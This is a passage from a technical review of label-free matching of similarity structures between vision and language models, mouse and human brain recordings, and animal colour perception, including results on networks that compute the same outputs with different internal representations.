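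Schnaus and colleagues also tried a test with unsorted images. They used an algorithm to group the images from one ten-class set into clusters, matched the cluster centres to the class names, and gave every image in a cluster the matched name. The best combination of models named 51.1% of the images correctly. Some of the errors come from the clustering, because a cluster may mix cats with dogs before any matching.

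### Single images and captions

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, moved from class averages to single images and captions. Their method matches clusters in the two spaces, then uses the matches to find a rotation from one to the other, much as mini-vec2vec does for text. They tested every combination of seven vision models and three language models.

They measured error as the share of candidates that landed closer to an image's translated position than the image's own caption did. Perfect matching gives 0 and guessing gives 0.5.

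| Method | Share of candidates closer than the correct one |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5 |
| Mini-vec2vec | 0.223 |
| The 2026 method | 0.154 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million image–caption pairs | 0.0006 |

Among 1,000 captions, the correct one would therefore rank behind about 154 others on average. This is far from matching each image to its own caption, but the translation preserves broad content. An image of a kitchen, for example, might land among captions about kitchens but not near its own. In a test with ten classes of images, the translated vectors identified the correct class 47.4% of the time on average. Most combinations still aligned about as well when the images and captions came from different collections, so that no image had a true caption.

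The researchers found that a labelled measure of similarity predicted how well the method would work, accounting for 69% of the variation in success across data from seven scientific fields. The comparisons ranged from pairs of models with almost nothing in common to pairs with nearly identical structures, and over that range even a coarse measure is a useful guide. It is much less useful for comparing two networks that both correlate with people at 0.4, since earlier results showed that structures with equal correlations can have very different matching rates.

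Calculating the labelled measure requires known pairs. Schnaus and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align. So someone without labels may get a pairing but not know whether to trust it.

### Matching text models

Label-free matching works much better between two text models. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia answers, then tested whether each translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to thousands of other candidates. In each of the 20 translations between five text models, this was true for 82% to 100% of texts.

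Six of those translations are poor evidence for the method because they were between models built on the same earlier network, BERT. Even without translation, 99% to 100% of the vectors were already closest to their correct matches. The table therefore includes only translations between models built on different networks.

| Translation | Texts tested | Closest to the correct vector |
|---|---|---|
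| Between text models | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 82–100% |
| Between text models | Tweets | 53–100% |
| Between text models | Medical records | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0–72% |

The method worked for most tweets, though they are much more colloquial than the training texts. It was far less accurate for medical records, which are full of specialised terms. This could mean that the models represent medical language differently, or that the translator was trained on too little of it to learn the right map. The poor results with CLIP could likewise be due to CLIP having learned partly from images, or to training having failed for some pairs.

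At least some of vec2vec's errors came from the method. Between the models E5 and GTR, it placed 82% of texts correctly in one direction and 84% in the other. Dar's mini-vec2vec reached 96% and 98% with a map that is nearly a rotation, so the two structures must have been more alike than vec2vec's results suggested. Jha and colleagues had also kept the best of several vec2vec runs. When Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues averaged over runs and pairs of text models in 2026, the share of candidates closer than the correct one was 0.41 for vec2vec, not far from guessing, and 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec. Mini-vec2vec's score worsened to 0.223 on images and captions, where the structures agree less closely.

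Jha and colleagues also gave several standard solvers an easier problem, in which both models had processed the same 8,192 texts. For models built on different networks, Gromov-Wasserstein did best of these solvers but still paired almost no texts correctly. The correct text's average rank was between about 2,660 and 3,890, compared with 4,096 for guessing. For the same pairs of models, mini-vec2vec's nearly rigid map placed at least 96% of texts correctly, so Gromov-Wasserstein had most likely failed to find a good match that existed.

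This weakens the negative results for THINGS. Takahashi and colleagues also used an entropic Gromov-Wasserstein solver on a large set, so some of their chance-level scores may be failed searches. Their solver matched hundreds of objects for the best CLIP networks, so it can succeed at this size. But it might succeed only when the structures agree unusually well, and then a score near zero would not distinguish a moderately similar network from an unrelated one. Starting the search from clusters, as the text methods do, would be a good way to test this.

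### Do models converge on one structure?

The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that as models and their training data grow, their representations converge on a shared structure, even if one model learns from images and another from text. The argument is that images and text reflect the same world, so models that learn enough from either should find the same relations among things. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for networks with the same kind of data and training objective. They conjecture that such networks become similar enough that a translation between them can be learned without paired examples.

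The results for text models support the stronger version fairly well, but the evidence across images and text is weaker. Schnaus and colleagues describe the extent of convergence as unclear, citing two critical papers from 2026, and find that broad clusters agree more consistently than close neighbours do. Some concepts may never converge. In 2025 they gave the example of freedom of speech, which people write about but cannot photograph.

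Size may not be the main cause of the similarity either. *DuoJEPA* (Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Balestriero and LeCun about JEPAs, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from that of another. Under the theorem, JEPAs that train separately on images and on text learn the same representation up to a rotation if the two views are separate observations of the same scene. If the views are altered versions of one observation, such as two crops of a photograph, the theorem only limits how far the representations can differ.

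*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports a test with good views of this kind, applying the 2026 matching method to a model with only 109 million parameters. Without using any pairs, the researchers classified 86.0% of images correctly in the ten-class test. The combinations in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* reached at most 82%, although some included models with seven or eight billion parameters. A model's size may therefore matter less than what it treats as two views of the same thing.

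### Shared sources

Models may also resemble people, and one another, because they learned from people. Language models learn from human writing, CLIP from captions and supervised networks from category names, and children learn from the same language. If English speakers often write about cats and dogs together, that could make the two more similar in a language model, in CLIP and in an English speaker's judgments. A match between any two of these would then be as much evidence of a common source as of independent convergence on the structure of the world.

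DINOv2's match with language models on ten classes is stronger evidence of independent convergence than a similar match by CLIP, because DINOv2 is trained only on images. Image-only networks are still an imperfect test, since people decide what to photograph and which photographs to collect. Researchers could go further by training language models on text with descriptions of how things look removed, or by comparing speakers of languages that divide the same objects differently.

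A match between two systems is still informative about hidden differences even if both learned from a common source. Two systems could learn the same names from the same captions and still arrange the named things differently, as the chance-level scores of several CLIP networks may indicate. When most items match, their relations agree as well as their names, whatever the reason. But a failed match doesn't show that the two systems represent an item differently. In the THINGS comparison, even for the best network, the solver failed to match 1,368 objects to their correct partners, and it paired many of them with objects that have related meanings. Before treating any of these failures as a difference between the network and people, we would need to know that the object can be identified from people's own data and that the labelled pairing does not fit better than the one the solver chose.

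## Brains and species

Nobody can match two brains neuron by neuron. Each mouse has its own neurons, and a recording probe reaches different ones in every animal. In people, anatomical landmarks show roughly which parts of two brains correspond, but even voxels in the same place pool the activity of different neurons. Investigators therefore compare how much the responses to different photographs differ within each brain. RSA assumes that each photograph in one brain corresponds to the same photograph in the other, and label-free matching tests whether these differences alone recover that pairing.

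### Matching mice with mice

In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) used public recordings from 32 mice, made with Neuropixels probes, thin needles that pick up the electrical activity of many neurons at once. The mice saw each of 118 black-and-white photographs of natural scenes 50 times, for a quarter of a second each time.

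Each mouse supplied only about 60 neurons per brain area on average, so the researchers randomly divided the mice into two groups of 16 and pooled each group's neurons as if they came from one animal. These "pseudo-mice" had between 400 and 1,200 neurons per area. The researchers measured the dissimilarity of two photographs by the cosine distance between the average activity patterns they evoked. They ran an entropic GW solver with 100 values of ε and repeated the procedure for ten random divisions of the mice.

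| Brain area | Photographs matched, on average |
|---|---|
| Anteromedial visual area | 100% |
| Primary visual cortex | 93.6% |
| Anterolateral visual area | 90.2% |
| Posteromedial visual area | 88.9% |
| Rostrolateral visual area | 71.1% |
| Lateromedial visual area | 47.4% |
| Visual thalamus | 2.8% |
| Hippocampus | 0.8% |
| Guessing | 0.85% |

The hippocampus, part of the memory system, is a useful control because the correlation between the two pseudo-mice there was close to zero, so the solver had no common structure to find. The visual thalamus, which passes signals from the eye to the cortex, is more puzzling because its correlation was about 0.4, but almost nothing matched. Takeda and colleagues suggest that its structure is less consistent from one animal to another. But the pseudo-mice were random halves of one pool, and chance differences in which neurons the probes reached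 could also have prevented a match. Splitting the thalamic neurons of the same 16 mice into two halves would help to distinguish these explanations. If those halves did not match each other either, we would have no reason to think that the mice differ.

The researchers also matched different areas with each other. Primary visual cortex matched the other areas at only 0% to 3%. Noise can't explain this, at least for the three other areas that matched themselves at nearly 90% or more. So two parts of the same visual system can arrange the same photographs differently, much as two layers of a network can. Some of the other areas were much more alike. For example, the anteromedial and anterolateral areas matched at 89.4%, with a correlation of 0.77.

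The correlation between primary visual cortex and the lateromedial area was 0.53, and the matching rate was 2.2%. Takeda and colleagues infer that these structures are too dissimilar for label-free matching. They may be right, but the results from the colour-blind groups showed that a matching rate near chance is a poor measure of the size of a difference, and another solver might do better.

### Matching groups of people

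For people, the researchers used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of high-resolution brain scans. Eight participants each saw the same 515 colour photographs three times. The researchers divided the participants into two groups of four, again in ten random ways, and joined the voxels within each group. They also counted how often a photograph and its partner belonged to the same category, out of 80 categories such as birds or chairs.

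| Brain area | Same photograph | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (primary visual cortex) | 21% | 37% |
| V2 | 20% | 38% |
| V3 | 7.2% | 29% |
| Posterior ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 41% |
| Anterior ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 42% |
| Occipital place area | 4.8% | 30% |
| Parahippocampal place area | 6.2% | 34% |
| Retrosplenial cortex | 0.5% | 20% |
| Medial temporal lobe | 0.5% | 20% |
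| Guessing | 0.2% | 18.7% |

The solver matched the most individual photographs in the early areas V1 and V2, and did best on categories in the ventral temporal cortex, which lies later in the visual pathway. Its errors there often paired related things, such as a dining table with a chair. Between different areas, it matched individual photographs only slightly more often than chance. RSA showed the relationships between areas more clearly, separating the early visual areas from the later ones.

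Takeda and colleagues attribute the lower rates in people to noisier recordings and smaller groups. The larger number of photographs probably contributed too, because each one had more near neighbours it could be mistaken for. The researchers did not match mice with people, and the two species saw different photographs.

They also tried to match individual mice and individual people, but the results were statistically unreliable. As with the colour ratings, random groups can match even if a minority of individuals have an unusual structure.

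### Translating between individual people

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, did match individuals, using the same eight people. Each person had also seen thousands of photographs that none of the others saw. The researchers learned the translation from those photographs alone and tested it on the 515 that all eight had seen.

To reduce noise, they first gave more weight, separately for each person, to voxels that responded consistently when a photograph was repeated. They then trained an encoder to turn about 85,000 voxel responses into 128 numbers that stayed nearly the same across repetitions of one photograph and differed between photographs. This step requires labels for which of a person's scans show the same photograph, but no labels matching scans between people.

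The translation follows mini-vec2vec, Dar's method for text models, which matches clusters by quadratic assignment and then fits and refines a rotation between the two spaces. The result depends on the initial clusters, so the researchers made ten candidate rotations for each of the 56 ordered pairs of people. Correct rotations should be cycle-consistent, meaning that translating from one person to a second and then to a third gives the same result as translating directly from the first to the third. The researchers chose the set of candidates that came closest to this across all groups of three people, without using the photographs' identities. They then combined the chosen rotations into one per person, which maps that person's vectors into a shared space.

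In the test, each translated vector had to find the vector for the same photograph among the other person's 515.

| Method | Correct photograph closest | Average rank of correct photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.2% | 258 |
| Entropic GW on compressed scans | 1.1% | 166 |
| Entropic GW on the encoders' vectors | 46.5% | 81 |
| Rotation learned without pairs | 78% | 2.7 |
| The same, through the shared space | 82% | 2.1 |
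| Rotation learned from paired photographs | 88% | 1.7 |

None of 10,000 random shuffles of the photographs' identities did as well as the shared space. Learning from paired photographs improved the result only a little. The 2025 study's failure to match individuals was therefore not evidence that people's visual representations differ in structure. The gap between the two GW results suggests that much of the problem was noise. GW also did far worse than the rotation on the same vectors. It had only the 515 test photographs to work with, but some of its errors may have come from failed searches, as they probably did for text models.

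Most photographs occupy corresponding positions in two people's spaces, so one person's structure is not a thoroughly relabelled copy of the other's, though smaller distortions could remain. Two people's dissimilarity matrices correlated at 0.63 on average, but a single person's matrices from separate repetitions correlated at only 0.53, so noise could account for much of the disagreement between people.

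The encoder also discards responses that vary between repetitions, so the match can't reveal differences between people in those responses. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that using the same encoder design and training objective for everyone may have contributed to the alignment. However, the vectors retain information about the original scans. A decoder trained to predict one person's voxel responses reached a correlation of 0.43 when given that person's own vectors and 0.35 when given other people's translated vectors.

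The same study compared people with four artificial networks, this time using paired photographs. A rigid map from the best network placed the correct photograph closest 29% of the time, and a more flexible linear map from another network reached 51%. Matching between people was far more accurate, even without pairs. This suggests that these networks arrange scenes differently from the human visual cortex, although the comparison somewhat favours people because their vectors all came from the same kind of encoder and the networks' did not.

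### Colour in macaques, bees and other animals

There seems to be no published study that matches the similarity structures of two species without labels, for colours or objects, though one may have been overlooked. Researchers have measured similarity in several species, but they use labels when they compare species item by item.

Macaques are the easiest animals to compare with people because their colour receptors are almost the same as ours. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) showed four macaques a coloured disc and then, after a short delay, four more discs, and rewarded them for looking at the one that matched. When the animals made a mistake, they tended to choose a similar colour, so their errors over 209,456 trials showed how similar they found the 64 hues.

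The researchers compared the macaques' errors at each hue with those in three human datasets. People's errors were biased towards four or five shared colour categories. The macaques showed no shared categories, and uneven spacing of the hues explained the pattern their errors had in common. One macaque had its own category, centred on a pea green, which averaging the four animals' data would have hidden. That animal had a small lesion in its visual cortex and saw the discs in a different layout from the others, so its category may not reflect ordinary variation between macaques.

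A category of this kind makes the animal mistake a colour at the edge for one near the centre more often than the reverse. A matrix that averages the two directions loses this evidence, so a label-free comparison should keep them separate. A near-symmetry would also make the comparison harder. The 64 hues form a ring in CIELUV, a standard colour space meant to make equal distances look equally different. For the macaques, the hues crowd together around teal and, less strongly, around peach, which lie almost opposite each other. Turning the ring halfway round would therefore put each crowded region close to where the other had been.

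*Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* also makes a labelled comparison, using RSA to relate the responses of several hundred macaque neurons to distances in the human colour space CIELUV.

In *Multidimensional scaling of color similarity in bees*, Backhaus, Menzel and Kreissl (1987) trained free-flying bees to find sugar solution at one of 12 coloured discs. They then removed the sugar, presented all 12 discs and recorded which ones the bees approached. A bee trained on one colour went to similar colours more often than to dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the distance between each pair of colours.

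Two dimensions, roughly hue and saturation, were enough to account for the bees' choices, whereas human colour similarity needs a third, brightness. Bees can distinguish lights that differ in intensity by 13.5%, but they ignored brightness in this task. They also combined the dimensions differently. If two colours differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on the other, the straight-line distance used for people is 5, but for bees the differences add up to 7. A bee's and a person's dissimilarity matrices would therefore differ even if both placed every colour at the same coordinates.

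Backhaus and colleagues did not need labels for this contrast, because it concerns the number of dimensions and the rule for combining them. But they did not match any bee colour with a human one. *Avian Visual Cognition* lists a similar 1972 study by Schneider, which applied multidimensional scaling to colour differences in pigeons.

### Objects in monkeys and people

*Representational maps in the brain* describes the best-known comparison of object representations. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed people and monkeys images of animate and inanimate things. They built dissimilarity matrices from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, using brain scans for the people and single-neuron recordings for the monkeys, and made a labelled comparison of the matrices with RSA.

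Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, used labels for a different purpose, to find which macaque and human brain areas correspond. They showed macaques 700 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset and compared responses photograph by photograph, correlating those at each recording site with those at each location in the human brain. A face-selective area in the middle of the macaque temporal cortex best matched the human fusiform face area, and one further forward best matched a face area in the human anterior temporal lobe.

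Because both species saw the same photographs, data like these would suit a label-free test, and investigators could check the result afterwards against the photographs' identities. But each macaque had only 11 to 74 recording sites, far fewer than the neurons in a pseudo-mouse, so investigators would probably need more recordings.

*Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* compares how well each species recognises the object in each image. The correlation with people was 0.77 for macaques and 0.73 for marmosets. These figures show that the species find the same images easy or hard, but they could do so without having the same similarity structure. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compares artificial networks with human scans and with macaque recordings. It also uses labels, and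 it tests whether the networks rank in the same order for both species without matching the species to each other.

### Obstacles to matching across species

Different receptors can change the whole similarity structure. Bees see ultraviolet light and people do not, so two sheets of paper that look the same to us may look different to a bee. *In the eye of the beholder* compares the colour classes people assign to fruit with distances between fruits in models of dog and bird vision. In the bird model, the fruits that people called red, green or yellow formed coherent clusters, but those they called orange, pink or white did not. The human classes were harder to separate in the dog model, since dogs have only two types of cone.

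If a dog cannot tell two colours apart, swapping them leaves its similarity structure exactly the same, so matching cannot determine which of the two corresponds to which human colour. Red-green colour blindness creates a milder version of this problem among humans.

Species may also differ in how many items they can distinguish. According to *Randomly weighted receptor inputs can explain the large diversity of colour-coding neurons*, bees discriminate single wavelengths best around 400 and 500 nanometres. A set of lights chosen to be distinct for people might therefore include several that bees confuse and omit ultraviolet colours that bees easily distinguish. Similarly, some human object categories, especially of inanimate things, are probably arbitrary collections for a monkey, according to *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure*.

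Finally, animals have no colour names that researchers could use to check a match. If both species receive the same stimuli, researchers can check the match against those instead. If each species needs its own set, there is no matching rate to calculate, and the match must be checked against something else. Cycle consistency is only a partial check because it can miss a systematic error. If every match between a bee and a person swapped the same two colours, translating from one bee to another and then to the person would still give the same result as translating directly from the first bee to the person.

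### Partial and unbalanced matching

Standard GW matching requires the plan to use all the weight of every item. Suppose one species distinguishes A, B and C from the earlier example, and another distinguishes P, Q, R and a fourth item, S. Each item in the first set has a weight of 1/3, and each in the second has a weight of 1/4. Even if A, B and C match P, Q and R perfectly, the plan must send some weight to S, so the GW distance cannot be zero.

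Partial matching fixes the total weight to be matched and leaves the rest out. If the total is 3/4, the plan can put 1/4 on each of the three correct pairs and nothing on S, for a cost of zero. Unbalanced matching leaves the total free but penalizes weight that the plan leaves out or uses more than once. With a very large penalty, it becomes the standard method. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Thual and colleagues that used an unbalanced version to align individual human brains.

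These methods suit items that have no counterpart, such as a bee's ultraviolet colours. They can also help when one species confuses two colours, if we first merge those colours into one item. The plan could then pair the merged colour with one of the two human colours and leave the other out, though there might be little basis for choosing between them. The methods don't correct distances that different receptors have stretched or compressed throughout the set, and they don't supply an anchor.

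Leaving items out also makes it easier to find a meaningless match. If the plan has to match only one item, it can pair any item with any other with no mismatch. Investigators should therefore report how much weight the plan left out, and compare the result with a match between two groups of the same species under the same settings. Leaving items out can also restore a symmetry. In an earlier section, adding a fifth item to the square reduced the number of perfect pairings from eight to one. If the plan leaves that item out, all eight are possible again.

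## Networks that behave alike but represent differently

A brain scan records activity patterns but not how the rest of the brain uses them. In a small artificial network, we can write down both the representation and the readout, and change one without the other. Suppose a network represents three items by two features, with P at (0, 0), Q at (1, 0) and R at (0, 2). Its readout adds the two features, each with a weight of 1. The table shows what happens if we multiply the first feature by 10 and divide its readout weight by 10, or if we instead flip that feature's sign and leave the readout alone.

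| | Original | First feature × 10, its weight ÷ 10 | Sign of first feature flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of Q | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Distance PQ | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Distance PR | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance QR | 2.24 | 10.20 | 2.24 |
| Outputs for P, Q and R | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, −1, 2 |

Rescaling changes no output for any item, but it makes R, instead of Q, the nearest neighbour of P. Label-free matching would even match Q to R and R to Q, because this pairs the shortest distance in one structure with the shortest in the other. A structural difference may therefore have no effect on behaviour.

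Flipping the sign doesn't change any distances, so the labelled correlation is 1 and pairing each item with itself gives a mismatch of 0. But if an output above zero counts as "yes", the answer for Q has changed from yes to no. A structural match therefore doesn't show that two systems use a representation in the same way.

### How much freedom a task leaves

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far a network's representation can vary while its outputs stay the same. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. These compute W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁x is the hidden representation. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. In our example, M multiplies one feature by 10. In general, the distances between hidden representations stay the same only if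 M is a rotation or a reflection.

Many sets of weights solve a given task equally well, and Braun and colleagues derived equations that describe all of them. Without further constraints, the hidden representation can take almost any form. One of their tasks was to link items to their places in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved it perfectly while the items' hidden representations formed the shape of an elephant.

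The training data determine a network's similarity structure if the network must also minimize either the sum of its squared activations and squared readout weights or the sum of all its squared weights. Each requirement leaves only rotations and reflections free, and these don't change the similarity structure. In the hierarchy task, the first requirement gave a structure that followed the hierarchy, while the second gave a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function but have different similarity structures, even when the data determine the structure under each requirement.

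This affects how we should interpret RSA. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among equally good solutions and correlated their similarity structures along the way. If a network met neither requirement, its correlations with other networks rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The correlations were steady only when both networks met one of the requirements.

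Noise in the weights can impose the first requirement. If the first feature's readout weight is off by 0.01, Q's output is off by 0.01 in the original network but by 0.1 in the rescaled one, where the weight multiplies an activation of 10. Braun and colleagues prove that, for suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with the sum of the squared activations and squared readout weights. If we multiply the first feature by α, it contributes α² + 1/α² to this sum, which is 2 in the original network (α = 1) and about 100 when α is 10.

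The effect of input noise and the accuracy on new inputs both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which stays the same when we rescale a feature and scale its readout weight by the inverse amount. Adding noise or requiring accuracy on new inputs therefore doesn't determine the similarity structure, and a network can generalise well with almost any such structure.

Most practical networks have nonlinear steps, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Rescaling by a positive factor also works exactly for ReLU. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. Before this change, the network's structure reflected the digit classes because they had trained it from small initial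 weights. Their results show which structures are possible, but ordinary training may produce a much narrower range.

### When outputs are nearly the same

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that give a vector to each input and to each possible answer. The larger the dot product of an input's vector with an answer's vector, the more probable the answer. The last layers of language models and many image classifiers work this way.

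If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and one model's vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's input vectors into the other's. The map may stretch some directions more than others, as our rescaling did, so identical probabilities don't guarantee identical distances. Comparing distances would first require a metric that the two models share.

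Nearly identical probabilities guarantee even less. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models in which each answer's vector points in a different direction from the centre, and each input lies near the direction of its own answer. The second model keeps the same directions but assigns them to different answers, and the inputs move with their answers, which this report calls relabelling the clusters. Both models give each input the same most probable answer, but they differ on the runners-up. If the cluster for cats is next to dogs in the first model and next to ships in the second, the first will give a picture of a cat a slightly higher probability of being a dog, and the second will give it a slightly higher probability of being a ship.

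Lengthening the answers' vectors makes every wrong answer less probable, so the two models' output distributions become more similar. As the researchers increased the length from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these distributions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the models' input vectors, which is 1 if a linear map relates the two sets, never rose above 0.001. A test that recorded only the most probable answers would find no difference between such models at any length.

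The researchers found a milder case in networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Two training runs of one design reached almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The two networks performed similarly despite their different structures, but their output probabilities were far from identical, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The researchers had also limited the vectors to two dimensions, which leaves little room for a class to be close to several others at once.

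Larger networks may differ less. Nielsen and colleagues compared networks with layers of 16 to 256 units on an artificial task, and the wider ones were more similar to one another in both outputs and representations.

Comparing two models' logits, the scores they convert into probabilities, is stricter than measuring KL divergence and gives a better guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that if two models' logits are close enough, a linear map approximately relates their representations. A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no answer's probability falls below some minimum τ in either model. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 possible next words, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee useless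 in practice.

This matters for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" network. The 2026 study found that students trained to minimise KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear function could extract from the teacher's representation. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved these concepts better.

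### The same picture from different parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks so small that a single picture shows everything each one does. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would be parents of the next generation. The researchers gave a second network the same architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. The two pictures look identical.

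The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has a symmetrical pattern only in its output, not in any of its 12 hidden layers. The researchers did not compute dissimilarity matrices, but matrices comparing pixels would probably reveal the difference, because a pixel and its mirror image should have much more similar activations in the bred network than in the trained one.

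Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time to see whether the difference had any consequences. Varying some weights in the bred network changed how far the mouth opened or made the skull wink, while every weight they varied in the trained network just distorted the picture. The two networks produce the same output for every possible input, so no behavioural test could distinguish them as they stand, but they would probably differ in what they could learn next. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent under observation but different under intervention.

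The researchers found the same contrast for two other images. They suggest that large language models are also disorganised inside, but this is a hypothesis, and their behavioural evidence for it is weak. For example, they found that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 could have separate mechanisms for adding different things, but this example involves a difference in behaviour, whereas the two skull networks behave alike.

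### A model's choices and its own activations

None of these networks had to judge how similar two things were. A model that does so has two similarity structures, one from its stated judgments and one from its activations. Schiekiera and colleagues compared the two in eight language models, over more than 17.5 million trials. They asked each model to choose among candidate words, as described earlier, and to give five free associations to each of the 5,000 nouns. The table shows how well several similarity structures correlate with the one from a model's activations, averaged over all models, layers and prompts.

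| Structure compared with a model's activations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the other models' activations | 0.74 |
| The model's own choices among candidates | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of word vectors learned from text | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an earlier language model | 0.11 |

Other models' activations were thus a better guide to a model's internal structure than its own judgments. Judgments and activations matched even less closely on nearest neighbours. On average, only one of the five words closest to a noun by a model's choices was also among the five closest by its activations.

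These figures don't mean that most of the judgments conflict with the activations, because the choices are a noisy measure. Each other word appeared as a candidate only once for a given noun. Averaging activations over seven models and all their layers gives a much smoother structure. The layer and the prompt also affect the result. The average correlation with the choices was 0.35 when the activations came from ordinary sentences and 0.46 when they came from the prompt used in the choice task. Repeating the choices with different sets of candidates would show how much of the remaining gap is noise.

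The choices contained some information specific to each model. Adding them to the other models' activations and the word vectors explained another 2.2% of the variance, on average, in activation similarities for held-out words. Still, a model's stated judgments are a limited guide to its activations, so we can learn little about how GPT-4 represents colours internally from its close match with people's colour ratings.

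Good answers can also come from a model whose activations lack the structure we might expect. An old theory of analogy holds that "king is to queen as man is to woman" works because the four words form a parallelogram in a space of meanings. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) tested how well closeness to a parallelogram predicted people's ratings of analogies. The effect was 0.193 in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, but only 0.033 to 0.094 in the activations of four large language models. Yet the analogies that language models produced fitted parallelograms particularly well in spaces like GloVe's. The models may compute analogies in some other way, or at positions in the text that the researchers did not measure.

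### Answers and structure compared with people's

Several studies from 2026 measure how well models agree with people both in their answers and in their similarity structure. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026), 211 people and several models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic or sentimental each sentence was. The sentences included idioms, jokes and slang. The researchers compared answers by correlating people's and models' average ratings for each type of sentence, and compared structure by applying RSA to the distances between sentences across the 40 questions. They ran the study twice, and the second prompt also told the models to stay within the scale and to justify each rating in one sentence.

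| Model | Answers, first prompt | Structure, first prompt | Answers, second prompt | Structure, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The researchers conclude that similar outputs may arise from different underlying representations. That goes beyond their data, because they calculated both the structure and the answers from the same ratings and did not examine any activations. Noise may also partly explain the lower figures for structure, since averaging over the sentences of a type removes noise that remains in the distances between single sentences.

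The two measures can still disagree for informative reasons. A rater who used the ten-point scale backwards, giving 2 in place of 9, would reverse every answer but leave every distance between sentences unchanged, as in the earlier sign flip. Smaller differences in how a model uses the scale could explain why Llama agreed with people more on structure than on answers with the first prompt. With the second prompt, its agreement on structure fell from 0.49 to 0.19 while its agreement on answers hardly changed, so its structure depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

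The gap between the measures was widest for idioms and slang, and larger models did not consistently close it. For emotional sentences, agreement on structure fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across three Gemma models of increasing size, though the largest did well on sarcasm and slang.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, did use activations. They took 385 personality scales, such as cold to warm, on which millions of volunteers had rated fictional characters. In the human structure, two scales are similar if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other. For the model structure, they prompted Qwen 2.5 7B to act out each end of a scale and subtracted the average activations for one end from those for the other. This gave each scale a direction in activation space, and they measured how similar two scales were by correlating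 their directions.

The two structures correlated at 0.77, and at 0.71 without comparisons between near-synonyms. Two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.998, so noise in the ratings cannot explain the gap between people and the model. The agreement was weakest for scales that hardly apply to most characters, such as Coke to Pepsi. Some of the agreement may arise because the prompts named the characters whom people had rated highest or lowest on each scale. For the 220 scales that the researchers could also test without names, the correlation was 0.78 with names and 0.64 without.

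Reversing every direction in the model would leave all these correlations unchanged, but warm characters would then register as cold. Another test in the study rules this out. The researchers gave the model quoted lines from 256 characters not used in the prompts and measured how far its activations pointed along each direction. The resulting profiles correlated positively with people's ratings for 95% of the characters. The median correlation was only 0.33, or 0.40 for the 195 scales on which the two structures agreed best.

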